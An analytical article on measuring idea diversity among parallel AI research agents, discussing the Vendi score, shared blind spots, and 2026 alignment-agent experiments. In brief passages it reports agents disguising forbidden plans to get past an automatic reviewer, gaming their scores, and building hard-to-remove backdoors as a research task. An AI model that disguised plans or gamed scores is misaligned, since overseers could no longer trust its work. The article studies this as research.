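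Xu and colleagues therefore also measured each idea's similarity to its nearest neighbour and averaged the results. In a larger test with 95 researchers, ideas from simple prompts had an average similarity of 0.331 across all pairs, but 0.704 to the nearest neighbour. The typical idea differed from most of the others but closely resembled at least one.

Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) also advise against using the average distance over all pairs. In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, they tested 21 measures on sets of 10,000 items whose diversity they controlled. They varied how many topics a set contained (variety), how evenly the items were spread over the topics (balance) and how unrelated the topics were (disparity), changing one at a time. Then they checked whether each measure ranked the sets in the right order. On sentences from Wikipedia, the all-pairs average did only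 about half as well as it had on artificial data, and several other measures beat it on all three properties.

The average distance to the nearest neighbour, called Chamfer distance, was much better. Its rank correlation with the true order on the Wikipedia sentences averaged 0.82, where 1 is perfect. The best measure overall, at 0.88, builds a network out of the embeddings and calculates the entropy of its structure. But no measure responded to only one of the three properties, so we can't tell from a change in a score which property changed. The ranking of measures also may not hold for a fleet, because nine research proposals of several pages each are very different from 10,000 sentences.

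### The Vendi score

The Vendi score combines the two approaches. Like entropy, it gives an effective number, and like the distance measures, it takes account of how similar the ideas are. Friedman and Dieng introduced it in *The Vendi Score* (2022). It takes three steps to calculate:

1. Put the similarity of every pair of ideas into a square table *K*, with 1 on the diagonal, since each idea is identical to itself.
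2. Divide the table by the number of ideas *n* and find its eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_n$. These add up to 1 and give the share of the group that lies along each of *n* independent directions. Identical ideas contribute to a single eigenvalue, while completely unrelated ideas get one each.
3. Take the entropy of those shares and convert it into an effective number:

$$VS = \exp\Bigl(-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\Bigr).$$

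When ideas in the same family are identical and ideas in different families have nothing in common, the score equals the effective number from the previous method, which is 2.3 for the fleet split six, two and one. But self-training and distillation are closely related, and if their similarity is 0.8, the score falls to 1.8. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the score to the other Hill numbers, so a researcher can again choose how much weight to give rare ideas.

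The Vendi Score depends on how the researcher measures similarity, and it ignores the quality of the ideas. Nine bad proposals with nothing in common would get the highest possible score for a group of nine. *Quality-Weighted Vendi Scores And Their Application To Diverse Experimental Design* (2024) adds a quality score for each item. This works when quality can be scored automatically, but on a fuzzy task somebody would first have to judge every idea.

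### Counting distinct ideas

Some researchers count the ideas left after removing duplicates. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto had a language model write 4,000 short research ideas on each of several topics. They treated an idea as a duplicate if its cosine similarity to any earlier one was above 0.8. About 200 of the 4,000 (5%) were distinct. Each new batch contained a smaller share of new ideas than the one before, until the number of distinct ideas hardly grew.

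The model behind the figure of 200 is now more than two years old and wrote its ideas without running experiments, so that figure is weak evidence about today's agents. The shape of the curve is more useful, because if the number of distinct ideas levels off, asking the same model again costs money and adds almost no new ones.

The share of distinct ideas is easy to misread because it falls as the pool grows. *Exploring Design of Multi-Agent LLM Dialogues for Research Ideation* (Ueda, Hirota and colleagues, 2025) applied the same 0.8 rule to ideas from GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model. When the model wrote ideas without criticising them, 69% were distinct, and after four rounds of self-criticism, 86% were. These figures are not directly comparable with the 5% figure, because they come from only 100 ideas for each topic and set-up.

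Pool size alone could produce a gap that large. If a model can produce only 200 ideas, all equally likely, a sample of 100 would contain about 79 different ideas, or 79% of the sample. A sample of 4,000 would contain all 200, which is only 5% of the sample. Comparisons of two fleets by this measure should therefore use the same number of ideas from each.

The rule also counts two ideas with a similarity of 0.81 as duplicates and two with a similarity of 0.79 as different, although no reader could tell which pair was more similar. The table below shows how much this cutoff and the other choices can matter. It compares four imaginary fleets of nine agents, assuming that agents in the same family have identical ideas unless the description gives a distance between them.

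| Fleet | Effective number of families | Average distance, all pairs | Vendi score | Distinct ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split 6, 2 and 1 over three unrelated families | 2.3 | 0.56 | 2.3 | 3 |
| Split 3, 3 and 3 over three unrelated families | 3.0 | 0.75 | 3.0 | 3 |
| Nine families, every pair of ideas 0.75 apart | 9.0 | 0.75 | 7.6 | 9 |
| Nine families, every pair of ideas 0.25 apart | 9.0 | 0.25 | 2.7 | 9 |

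A fleet with three ideas has the same average distance as one with nine. The fleet in the last row resembles the researchers who all rely on the weak model's confidence. It gets the maximum score for families and distinct ideas because each pair falls just below the threshold for duplicates. Its Vendi score, however, is lower than that of the fleet with three ideas.

### Running the fleet again

All these measures describe one fleet on one occasion. To find out whether a fleet would find the same thing again, researchers have to start it several times from the same point, without contact between the runs, and compare what comes out. If there are *R* runs and $n_j$ of them give answer *j*, the share of pairs of runs that agree is

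$$A = \frac{\sum_j n_j(n_j-1)}{R(R-1)} .$$

For the winning material in Kim's experiment, this is (15 × 14)/(16 × 15), or 0.875. But no two of the sixteen sessions logged the same first five actions, so the same formula gives zero for those actions. How diverse Kim's sessions were depends on whether one compares their actions, their strategies or their conclusions.

Other experiments with repeated runs found both diversity and convergence. *AutoScientists* (2026) describes three runs in which teams of agents tried to improve the training of a small language model. The teams explored different directions but ended with almost the same score (0.9777, 0.9795 and 0.9780). In *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026), an AI researcher looked for ways to make other agents cooperate in games with shared resources. Independent runs with the same goal arrived at the same core strategies. All four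 runs added a fairness rule when the goal was to help the worst-off player, and none of the four did when the goal was total output, so the convergence came at least partly from the goal.

The opposite happened in *Fork-and-Flush* (2026). Eight runs with the same model and the same starting point got stuck at very different scores. Each run settled in its own region of similar solutions, called an "idea basin", and kept refining the solutions there. On a task like that, restarting is an easy way to get diversity, even though each run explores little. The experiments cover too few tasks to predict which pattern an alignment problem would follow.

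Comparing ways of organising a fleet also requires repeated runs. When Chen and colleagues removed parts of their set-up one at a time, such as the shared forum, the scores changed by several points. But scores varied more than that between repeats of a single condition, so they treat the comparison as only suggestive. Wen and colleagues ran one team of nine agents for each condition and estimated the uncertainty in their entropy figures by resampling individual agents. Since those agents could read one another's posts, one early success could have led several of them in the same direction. The error bars therefore probably understate how differently a second team might have behaved.

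Runs may agree because the answer is right, because the goal leaves little choice, or because they make the same mistake. Kim could tell these cases apart only by checking the database for invalid entries before the experiment and hiding the results from the agents.

### When every copy has the same blind spot

Suppose that each attempt at a problem has a 0.05 probability of success, as long as the model is able to consider the right approach. But with probability 0.4, something in the model's training rules that approach out, for every copy at once. The probability that at least one of *N* copies succeeds is

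$$P(N) = 0.6 \times \bigl(1 - 0.95^{N}\bigr).$$

Ten copies succeed about 24% of the time and a hundred about 60%. A thousand copies also succeed about 60% of the time, because no copy can succeed in the remaining 40% of cases.

Suppose instead that the hundred agents are split into ten groups of ten, with a different model for each group, and that the models' blind spots are independent. Each group has a 24% chance of success, so all ten fail with probability $0.76^{10}$, or about 6%. At least one group therefore succeeds about 94% of the time.

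| How the 100 agents are divided | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|
| 1 group of 100 | 60% |
| 2 groups of 50 | 80% |
| 5 groups of 20 | 91% |
| 10 groups of 10 | 94% |
| 100 groups of 1 | 95% |

Most of the gain comes from the first few groups. A second independent model raises the chance of success by 20 percentage points, while going from ten models to a hundred adds less than two points. There aren't a hundred independent models to choose from, but that limits the gain only slightly.

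Real models are unlikely to have fully independent blind spots either, because they learn from much of the same text. Suppose that half of the 0.4 is common to all of them. With probability 0.2, a gap in the published literature makes every model miss the right approach, and otherwise each model independently has a 0.25 probability of missing it. Each model alone still misses the right approach 40% of the time. But ten groups of ten now succeed only 78% of the time, and adding more groups can't raise that above 80%. The benefit of using different models therefore depends on how much of the blind spot they share, which can't be inferred from the number of models.

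These probabilities are invented, but the calculation shows why a shared blind spot is hard to detect. A single attempt succeeds 3% of the time on average (0.6 × 0.05). Someone who knew only that figure and assumed the attempts were independent would expect at least one of a hundred agents to succeed 95% of the time. Checking the correlation between attempts would hardly help, because the correlation between the outcomes of any two copies is only about 0.02, which a small experiment could not distinguish from zero.

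None of the measures of ideas would reveal a shared blind spot either. The hundred agents could be spread evenly over eleven families of ideas and still all miss a twelfth. If they all fail on a particular problem, they may share a blind spot, or the problem may just be hard.

A better test is to give the agents many problems with known solutions and count how many none of the agents solve. With the probabilities above, a hundred copies would all fail on about eight problems out of twenty. If their attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, they would all fail on about one. The solutions need to be newer than the model's training data, because the model may have memorized older ones, and few alignment problems would meet that requirement.

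### How the measures mislead

The effective number of families can change a great deal with how the researcher defines a family, even when the agents' work stays the same. In the earlier example, nine agents were split six, two and one, which gave an effective number of 2.3. If the researcher treats self-training and distillation as a single family, the split becomes eight and one, and the effective number falls to 1.4. If she instead divides self-training into three subtypes with two agents each, it rises to 4.9.

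This happens with real data too. When Chen and colleagues sorted their agents' methods by the basic type of training, one type dominated for each of the ten failures. When they used finer families taken from the research literature on each failure, the agents working on three of the failures still seemed to be exploring at the end. Neither classification is wrong, but they give different impressions of how much the agents explored.

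Some methods also fit several families. One of the best in Wen and colleagues' experiment searches the strong model's internals for signs of which answers are true, uses those signs to weight each label, improves the result with an evolutionary search, and averages over sixteen versions. It could go under model internals, confidence weighting, evolutionary methods or ensembles, which are all families on their list. A truly new idea fits no family and goes under "other", where two unrelated inventions count as the same direction.

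In both experiments, the model that sorted the ideas was closely related to the model that produced them. Wen and colleagues had Claude label ideas from agents that also ran on Claude. Chen and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 to define the families, assign methods to them and power the agents. If a model overlooks a distinction when it proposes methods, it may well overlook it again when it labels them, giving two different ideas the same label. It could also treat a trivial variation as important at both stages. Neither team reports how often people would have assigned the same labels.

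Human labels have weaknesses too. Kim sorted the sixteen sessions into four strategies himself after reading their reports, and no second person checked his labels. A careful study would have several people and several unrelated models label the same sample and would report how often they agreed. Chen and colleagues averaged three models' ratings on a different question, how novel each method was, but all three models were versions of Claude.

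Embeddings don't need labels, but they depend on wording. The same method can get vectors that are far apart if one agent describes it in the vocabulary of statistics and another in that of neuroscience. Two proposals can also get similar vectors when they differ only in one decisive word, such as whether to keep or discard the examples on which two models disagree. Agents in one fleet may also follow a common template, which makes their reports look more alike than their methods are. To reduce such effects, *Fork-and-Flush* strips out similarities that come only from programming style and shared code before comparing solutions.

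The choice of embedding model also matters. Su and colleagues found that the average distance over all pairs was a poor guide to both variety and balance with one model, but a reasonable guide to both with another. As they expected, a model designed to recognise writing style did not pick up diversity of meaning. Two studies that use different embedding models can therefore reach different conclusions about which fleet is more diverse, even if they apply the same formula to the same ideas.

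All of these problems get worse when agents have something to gain from a high score. An agent that must appear different from its neighbours can rename its method, add a component that does nothing, or describe an ordinary step in unusual terms. This is far easier than finding a new approach, and agents already do something similar to get past other checks. In 8 of the 39 cases of cheating that Chen and colleagues confirmed, the agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan so that the automatic reviewer would approve it.

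Chen and colleagues also tried requiring novelty. In two extra runs, an agent could train a method only if another model rated the method surprising enough, but the agent could resubmit as often as it liked. For sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, the winning method's novelty score rose from 39 to 64 out of 100, but the method did worse than the one found without the novelty requirement in a broader test of the model's behaviour. For power seeking, the novelty score rose by a similar amount and the method did much better. The score alone was therefore not enough to distinguish a useful new idea from a merely unusual one.

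Differences in what a method does are harder to fake than differences in how an agent describes it. In weak-to-strong supervision, for example, researchers could compare which test questions each trained model gets wrong. Two methods that fail on the same questions add little to each other, even if they have different names and their embeddings are far apart. Comparing errors is a more direct way to find shared blind spots, but it requires a reliable answer key.

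## What parallel agents did in alignment experiments

The results of Anthropic's two 2026 experiments with parallel alignment agents seem to conflict on the value of diversity. In April, a fleet made much more progress when each agent started in a different direction. In August, most fleets settled on a single approach, and how broadly a fleet searched had no visible relation to its score.

### Nine agents on one problem

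For the weak-to-strong experiment, Wen and colleagues used two Qwen models as the weak teacher and the strong student. They prepared three kinds of question, each with two possible answers: which of two chatbot replies people prefer, whether a maths solution is correct, and whether code is correct. The agents developed their methods on the chat questions only. Wen and colleagues kept the maths and code questions for a later test because agents had found ways to answer them without learning from the weak teacher.

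The measure of success was performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student's score} - \text{weak teacher's score}}{\text{fully supervised score} - \text{weak teacher's score}}$$

The fully supervised score is the strong model's score after training on correct answers. If the weak teacher gets 60% of the test questions right and the fully supervised model gets 80%, a method that brings the strong model to 70% has a PGR of 0.5.

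The two human researchers reached a PGR of 0.23 with the best of the four published methods they tuned. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97. In the invented example, these scores correspond to 64.6% and 79.4% correct.

The comparison favours the agents in two ways. They had 800 hours of working time, while two people working eight-hour days for a week have 112. They could also submit predictions as often as they liked and keep whichever scored best on the test questions, so 0.97 probably overstates how well the winning method would do on new questions. But the gap is so large that this selection probably doesn't explain all of it.

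The agents found several quite different ways of beating the researchers. Wen and colleagues describe five:

| Method | How it treats the weak teacher's labels | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| Probe with evolutionary search | Trusts a label more when signals inside the strong model agree with it | 0.93 |
| EM posterior | Estimates how often the teacher is wrong on each type of example and corrects the labels | 0.78 |
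| Overlap density | Keeps the half of the examples whose labels best fit the strong model's own grouping of the data | 0.75 |
| MDL curriculum | Trains first on the labels the teacher is sure of, then on all of them | 0.68 |
| Epiplexity | Softens the labels of examples that the strong model hardly learns from | 0.62 |
| Researchers' best method | Tuned version of a published method | 0.23 |

Wen and colleagues picked these examples because they were interesting, so the table isn't a representative sample of what the agents produced. But it shows that the choice of direction mattered on this problem. An agent could have spent days competently refining the last of the five methods and still been 0.31 behind an agent that started from the model's internals.

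### With and without starting directions

Wen and colleagues ran two fleets of nine agents each to test whether it helped to give agents different starting points. In one fleet, each agent's instructions suggested a different one. Anthropic describes these suggestions as intentionally ambiguous. One agent was advised to use interpretability tools, which examine what happens inside a model, and another to think about reweighting the training data. The agents in the other fleet received no such suggestions.

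The seeded fleet improved faster and produced the PGR of 0.97. The unseeded fleet reached a little under 0.69, almost three times the human baseline. Directed seeding therefore added about 0.28, slightly more than the human baseline. The unseeded fleet still closed about two thirds of the gap, which is a good result.

The unseeded agents soon concentrated on a few families of methods, including self-training. This is the entropy collapse that Wen and colleagues warn about. A vague sentence at the start of the work was enough to keep the seeded agents spread across different methods, although they too shared their findings and code.

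Anthropic suggests that a large volume of ideas might make up for the research taste that today's models are said to lack. Wen and colleagues ask whether researchers need taste at all, or just diversity. They point out that an elegant method may do worse in practice than simple self-distillation. The results from the two fleets support diversity more than volume. Both fleets had nine agents, so the unseeded one could generate ideas at a similar rate, but it still fell well short of the other.

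The seeded fleet may also have done better because its starting directions came from people who knew the field and contained useful hints. One direction suggested interpretability tools, which may have been a good hint, since the method that scored 0.93 relies on the strong model's internals. Separating the effect of the hints from the effect of spreading the agents out would require giving all nine agents the whole list of directions and letting each choose. If that fleet also collapsed and scored 0.69, the spread itself must have mattered. If it reached 0.97, the seeded fleet's advantage may have been mostly information. Neither of the April fleets was set up that way, and with only one fleet of each kind, luck could also explain part of the gap.

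### Beyond the original questions

Wen and colleagues then applied two of the fleet's methods to the maths and code questions, adjusting settings such as the learning rate but not the methods themselves. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, about double the human baseline for code. The other reached 0.75 on maths but made the student worse on code. It depended heavily on the strong model's untrained guesses, which are much less accurate for code than for maths.

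The scores on the chat questions don't reflect this benefit of diversity. If all the agents had settled on methods that rely on the strong model's guesses, they might still have done well on the chat questions, but all their methods could have failed on code. When two methods rely on different things, one may still work if the other fails. However, testing only two methods doesn't show how often this would happen.

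The production trial on Claude Sonnet 4 improved the score by half a point, which is within the noise. In its summary, Anthropic says the trial used the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues say it used the EM posterior method, which had scored 0.78, and that the method that scored 0.97 has not had a production trial. They attribute the failure to the strong model's preferences between pairs of answers, which were too weak on the production data to correct many labels. They suspect that a better way of asking for those preferences would help.

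### Five agents on each of ten failures

The August experiment was much broader. Chen and colleagues chose ten ways in which a language model can misbehave, including deception, sycophancy, social bias, prompt injection and reward hacking. In prompt injection, a model obeys instructions that somebody has hidden in the text it is processing. In reward hacking, it exploits a flawed measure of its goal instead of doing what the user wants. Each failure had its own small target model, with two to seven billion parameters.

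Four agents first surveyed the published literature on the failure and wrote a shared guide to existing methods, with recipes. Five other agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel. In each round, an agent read the guide and the leaderboard, searched the web, ranked a few candidate methods and wrote up its choice as a short paper. Once an automatic reviewer had approved the code, the agent trained the target model and submitted it for scoring. It began the next round in a fresh session, with only a file of notes on what it had already tried.

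The score combined three to five benchmarks for the failure. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the headroom, the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect one, the method closed. They combined these shares using the geometric mean, which penalises uneven progress. A method that closes 80%, 80% and 5% of the headroom on three benchmarks scores 32%, whereas the ordinary average would be 55%.

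All ten fleets improved their scores, and for every failure the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Twenty-eight experienced researchers contributed ideas for seven of the failures, and the agents' best method overtook the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a result, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest.

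The methods varied much less than the failures. For sycophancy, 98% of the agents trained the target model on its own non-sycophantic answers, which builds on a method published in 2023. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers so that it favours the better one. For jailbreaks, where a user tries to trick a model into giving harmful help, the agents combined ordinary safety training with edits to the part of the model's internal state that governs refusals. Chen and colleagues attribute the convergence to the dominant literature on each failure, which fits the finding that the favoured method differed from one failure to another.

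The agents could change course. On jailbreaks and on concealing uncertainty, where a model answers confidently although it doesn't know, they began mostly with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on examples of good answers. About halfway through, they moved to preference optimisation because it was scoring better. Zollman's scientists, by contrast, never return to a method once everyone has dropped it. A fleet that can still switch loses less by agreeing early, but it can only switch to a method that at least one agent has tried.

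### Breadth and score

Chen and colleagues report that how broadly the agents explored did not correlate with how well they did. Their evidence is two curves for each failure, which track the diversity of recent methods and the best score so far. Averaged over the ten runs, diversity fell only slightly while the best score kept rising. Evenness stayed near 0.5 throughout, which for a failure with seven to ten families of methods is equivalent to using about three families equally.

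The detailed curves in the appendix support a more favourable view of diversity. The fleets reached about 80% of their final score in the first quarter of a run. Chen and colleagues infer that the exploratory phase was the productive one and that the later, more uniform phase added the rest.

But the best score so far would rise quickly at first whether or not diversity had anything to do with it. Suppose a run produces 160 methods whose scores are random draws from a distribution that never changes. If scores are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the expected best of *n* methods is $n/(n+1)$, so the first 40 methods already reach 98% of the final best. If high scores are much rarer, as in an exponential distribution, the expected best is proportional to

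$$1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{n},$$

and the first 40 methods reach 76%. The observed 80% lies between the two. The early gains could therefore have come from a search whose diversity and quality never changed.

The same curves are also weak evidence against diversity, because evenness hardly varied and so couldn't explain much of the change in anything else. The absence of a relationship would be more informative if each fleet had spent half its time at an evenness of 0.2 and half at 0.8.

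One can also compare the ten fleets with each other. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner), an earlier version of the paper, gives the headroom that the best method closed for each failure. The right-hand column marks the three fleets that, according to the later version, were still exploring at the end.

| Failure | Headroom closed | Still exploring at the end |
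|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 96% | Yes |
| Deception | 82% | No |
| Prompt injection | 79% | No |
| Jailbreaks | 67% | No |
| Social bias | 60% | No |
| Privacy violation | 57% | Yes |
| Power seeking | 41% | No |
| Hallucination | 40% | Yes |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | No |
| Sycophancy | 26% | No |

The three fleets that kept exploring closed 64% of the headroom on average, and the other seven closed 56%. With only ten fleets and scores ranging from 26% to 96%, an eight-point difference means very little. Each fleet also worked on a different problem with different benchmarks, so the table can't show what a given fleet would have scored if it had explored more.

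### When a fleet runs again

The alignment team at Arcadia Impact, an AI safety organisation, has some evidence on how much luck matters. It described three experiments with fleets of four to six Claude agents and repeated two of them. Both repeats arrived at the same strategies as the originals. The team had expected them to unfold differently, since each fleet makes hundreds of submissions and could go in many directions.

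In one experiment, the agents had to hide a backdoor (a trigger that changes a model's behaviour) in a model so that later training would not remove it. They found the official test too easy and built harder ones. When the team repeated the experiment with one fewer agent, the new group did the same and tried methods equivalent to the first group's.

The other repeat involved an essay for which agents had to collect evidence that AI safety researchers have been absorbing Claude's opinions. For the second run, the team switched from Claude Fable 5 to Claude Opus 4.8 and changed the length of the run and the number of agents. Agents in both runs still examined the same evaluation software, calculated the share of its code changes that Claude had written, and used that figure as their main evidence, though nobody had suggested it. In both Anthropic's and Arcadia Impact's experiments, some agents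 also gamed their scores instead of working on the problem.

There were only two repeats, both with models from the same company, and the team judged similarity by reading the logs rather than measuring it numerically. Other agents have behaved quite differently. The eight runs in *Fork-and-Flush* ended in separate clusters of ideas, with best scores from 68.3 to 100.0.

If weak-to-strong fleets resemble Arcadia Impact's, a second pair would probably show the same advantage for seeding. If they resemble the runs in *Fork-and-Flush*, much of the gap between 0.69 and 0.97 could be due to chance. A fleet of nine agents that share their findings should vary less than single runs do, because one lucky agent can improve the results of all the others, but nobody has measured how much less.

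### Asking an agent for similar ideas

More repeated runs are available for agents that work alone on standard machine-learning tasks. *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?* (Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2025) analysed 11,000 runs on MLE-bench, a set of 75 past competitions from Kaggle, where people compete to build the most accurate model for a given dataset. The runs used six language models in two agent frameworks, the software that controls when a model proposes an idea, fixes a bug or improves an earlier solution.

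Each run began with up to five initial ideas. Audran-Reiss and colleagues recorded the type of model each idea would train, such as a decision tree or a neural network for images, and calculated the entropy of these types to measure how varied the ideas were. Agents with more varied initial ideas won medals more often (correlation 0.57).

This correlation alone doesn't show that variety helps, because a stronger language model might produce both more varied ideas and better code. The agents fell into two clusters, and those running on OpenAI's o3 and gpt-oss were more diverse and won more medals than those running on Llama Maverick, Devstral and CWM. *FML-bench* (2025) partly avoids this problem by comparing three research agents that use the same language model. The agents that explored more diversely tended to do better. TheAIScientist had an average diversity score of 24.66 and AIDE 23.50,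 while Claude Code, which did worse overall, had 8.75. But these agents also differ in how they organise a search, so diversity still may not be the cause.

Audran-Reiss and colleagues therefore ran an experiment with a single language model, DeepSeek R1, on 22 of the competitions, with ten runs per competition in each of two frameworks. The normal agent saw descriptions of its earlier ideas, with instructions to vary them and to move from a simple idea to more advanced ones. For the other version, the researchers removed those instructions and told the agent to propose ideas similar to its earlier ones. This version won fewer medals than the normal agent and also did worse on other measures of performance.

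This is better evidence of cause and effect than anything in the two alignment experiments, because the researchers controlled the diversity and repeated every condition. But they also removed the agent's instruction to try advanced ideas, which might have lowered its medal count even if variety made no difference. And telling an agent to repeat itself is a stronger intervention than leaving it alone, so the experiment may exaggerate how much a fleet loses when its agents converge without being told to.

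It also concerns one agent with five ideas. If all five use a kind of model the agent can't get to work, the whole run may fail. Varied ideas protect the agent against its own programming errors as well as a bad choice of direction. A fleet that shares working code needs less protection against programming errors.

### Why April and August disagree

One possible explanation is that the agents in August already had good published methods, so further exploration had little to offer. They began with a guide to methods that other people had developed for exactly the failure in question. In April, the published methods reached only 0.23, so a fleet that stayed close to the literature could miss large improvements.

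The August scores support this only in part. Agreement was strongest on sycophancy and power seeking, where the best methods closed just 26% and 41% of the headroom, which is the distance to a perfect score. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods followed one published idea. Perhaps nothing better exists for a model that small. A perfect score may be out of reach, whereas PGR is measured against a level that the strong model demonstrably attains. But the agents may also have missed better methods. There is a sign of this for power seeking, where an agent that had to propose novel methods found one that did much better in a broader test of behaviour.

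Parallel agents can also explore too little to show whether another approach would work better, as in an experiment at the technology company ByteDance. In *Athanor*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) had four agents running on Claude Opus 5.5 train a raw language model into a general assistant over 104 hours. The result roughly matched the version that the model's developer had released. Within the first hour, all four agents had chosen the same public dataset as their main source. It made up 76% to 87% of the public data in each agent's first training mixture. The agents looked at only 43 of the 447 datasets available to them, and none ran a controlled comparison with another source.

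At hour 36, one of the agents noticed that every model the team had trained depended on that one dataset. It started a new line of models from different data. The new line stayed near a score of 55, while the team's best was near 62, and the agent dropped it after one round of experiments. The same thing happened with a second alternative. These results are only weak evidence that the early choice of dataset was right, because the new line was competing with models that four agents had been improving for a day and a half. An approach that would do better given the same attention could easily score lower at that stage.

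Zhou and colleagues call the diversity of the agents' ideas the clearest limit they observed. The agents scored 60 within the first day and gained only about seven more points in the remaining three, mostly by merging and refining closely related models. This could mean that the agents had exhausted one direction, or that the model was close to the best it could do. Zhou and colleagues ran a single campaign and did not compare the team with a more diverse one.

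Differences in difficulty are another possible explanation. In the simulations by Zollman and by Rosenstock and colleagues, diversity helps only when the better option is hard to identify. The agents in August overtook the best human ideas within a working day, which suggests that good methods were fairly easy to find. In April, the five example methods ranged from 0.62 to 0.93, so there was more to gain from changing direction.

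Difficulty also varied within the August experiment, but the fleets with the hardest problems don't seem to have gained the most from exploring. Among the four failures with the lowest scores, only hallucination had a fleet that kept exploring. That fleet closed 40% of the headroom, about the same as the fleets for power seeking and concealing uncertainty, which had narrowed their search. This is one case, and a low score is a poor measure of difficulty when the benchmarks differ so much. The explanation remains possible, but the August data give it little support.

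The most convincing explanation is that the two experiments measured different things. The researchers decided which fleet would be diverse in April, but in August diversity depended on what the agents happened to do, so it could be a result of their success as well as a cause. A fleet that finds a good method early has reason to concentrate on it, while one that finds nothing has reason to keep looking. Successful fleets would then tend to be less diverse than unsuccessful ones, even if every fleet would have gained from more exploration. This could cancel out the benefit of diversity and leave no correlation between diversity and success.

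One result from August is hard to explain this way. Chen and colleagues also gave five agents different human-written ideas to start from, controlling the starting points as in April, but this did not improve performance. However, the ideas were specific, while the April directions were vague, and the August agents had also read the shared guide to the literature. They also ran on a newer model, and there were five of them instead of nine, so seeding had less duplicated effort to prevent. Any of these differences might explain the result, but no experiment has varied them one at a time.

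On balance, the evidence suggests that diversity helps when the agents' usual approach is well short of the best available. April's seeded fleet and the MLE-bench experiment both support this. The August experiment shows that a fleet can make steady progress without much diversity, but not that more diversity would have been useless. A direct test would run ten seeded and ten unseeded fleets on one failure, such as sycophancy. At the published $4 per agent-hour, a fleet of five agents working for 48 hours costs $960, so inference for the twenty fleets would cost about $19,000, plus the cost of the GPUs.

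## Why agents converge, and whether different models help

Agents can settle on the same approach because of how a developer trained their model, first on text and later on human preferences. They can also converge because researchers have them read the same papers before they begin or work towards the same score. Adding models from other developers could widen the search if training is the main cause, but those models may well settle on the same approach too if the main cause is the shared reading or score.

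### How each cause works

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. The model learns which ideas people usually mention in a given context, so common ideas become likely answers and rare ideas unlikely ones. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (Deng, Brucks and Toubia, 2026) contrasts the model with a group of people, each of whom knows only a small and peculiar part of what humanity knows. Asked for a fitness product, a birdwatcher might suggest an app that plans hikes around seasonal migration, while a sedentary software engineer might suggest turning workouts into a game. A language model has trained on text from both, but every session draws on the same pooled knowledge. Different developers also use much of the same public text, so their models may give the same ideas high probability.

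Preference training comes later. People rate or compare answers, and the developer trains the model to produce answers of the kind they rate highly. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters tend to favour familiar-sounding text even when it is no better, which they call typicality bias. They tested this on HelpSteer, a set of ratings that scores correctness and overall helpfulness separately. From it they took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness. Raters tended to find an answer more helpful if a base model, one that has had only the first stage of training, gave it a higher probability. The model they fitted is

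$$R = q + \alpha \log p + \varepsilon,$$

where *R* is an answer's rating, *q* is its real quality, *p* is its probability under the base model, and ε is noise. The strength of the bias, α, came out at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another.

Preference training usually maximises the rating while penalising the model for moving far from the base model. If β is the weight of that penalty, the best solution among answers of equal real quality is

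$$p^{*} \propto p^{\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta},$$

where $p^{*}$ is the answer's probability after preference training. Any positive bias makes γ greater than 1, so answers that were already likely become likelier still.

Suppose a base model proposes three equally good directions: self-training with probability 0.5, data filtering with 0.3, and using the strong model's internals with 0.2. The table shows what happens as γ rises. The last column covers the case where a second model ranks the same directions in the opposite order.

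| γ | Self-training / filtering / internals | Chance that none of nine agents tries internals | Chance that two agents on the same model agree | Chance that agents on the two opposite models agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% / 30% / 20% | 13% | 38% | 29% |
| 3 | 78% / 17% / 5% | 63% | 64% | 11% |
| 5 | 92% / 7% / 1% | 92% | 85% | 2% |

These invented values illustrate how the two training causes interact. The training text determines which answer is most likely, and preference training makes the model give that answer more often. Separate preference training therefore makes two developers' models more alike if they start with the same most likely answer. It makes them less alike if they start with different ones, and mixing the models would then help a great deal.

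The formula applies to answers of equal quality. When one answer is clearly better, its quality also counts. But raters can rarely tell which of several untried research directions will work, so typicality probably influences their ratings more for research directions than for arithmetic problems with one right answer.

If an agent reads five papers at the start of a session, they affect everything it writes afterwards, because a language model generates each word from the words before it. Deng and colleagues describe a similar effect within a single list of ideas, where an early suggestion of a device that tracks progress leads to more devices with sensors and analytics. They call this fixation, the term for the same tendency in people.

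A shared score leads agents to explore fewer methods as the work proceeds. A leaderboard shows every agent which method is ahead, and improving that method is usually easier than starting another. Each improvement makes untested methods look worse by comparison. An agent running on another developer's model would see the same leaderboard and have the same reason to refine the leading method.

### What separates the causes

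Tülu 3 is a family of open models with a public copy from each stage of training, so researchers can directly test how each stage affects diversity. Zhang and colleagues had the 70-billion-parameter versions continue poems and measured diversity as 100% minus the average similarity. Diversity fell from 45.4% in the base model to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after preference training.

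Preference training therefore halved the remaining diversity, as the theory predicts. But supervised fine-tuning had already removed more than that, and biased raters can't explain that loss because the stage uses no ratings. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that whether fine-tuning reduces or increases diversity depends on the model and the data, and that some models come out more varied than the text they were trained to imitate. The loss in Tülu may therefore come from that family's particular training data.

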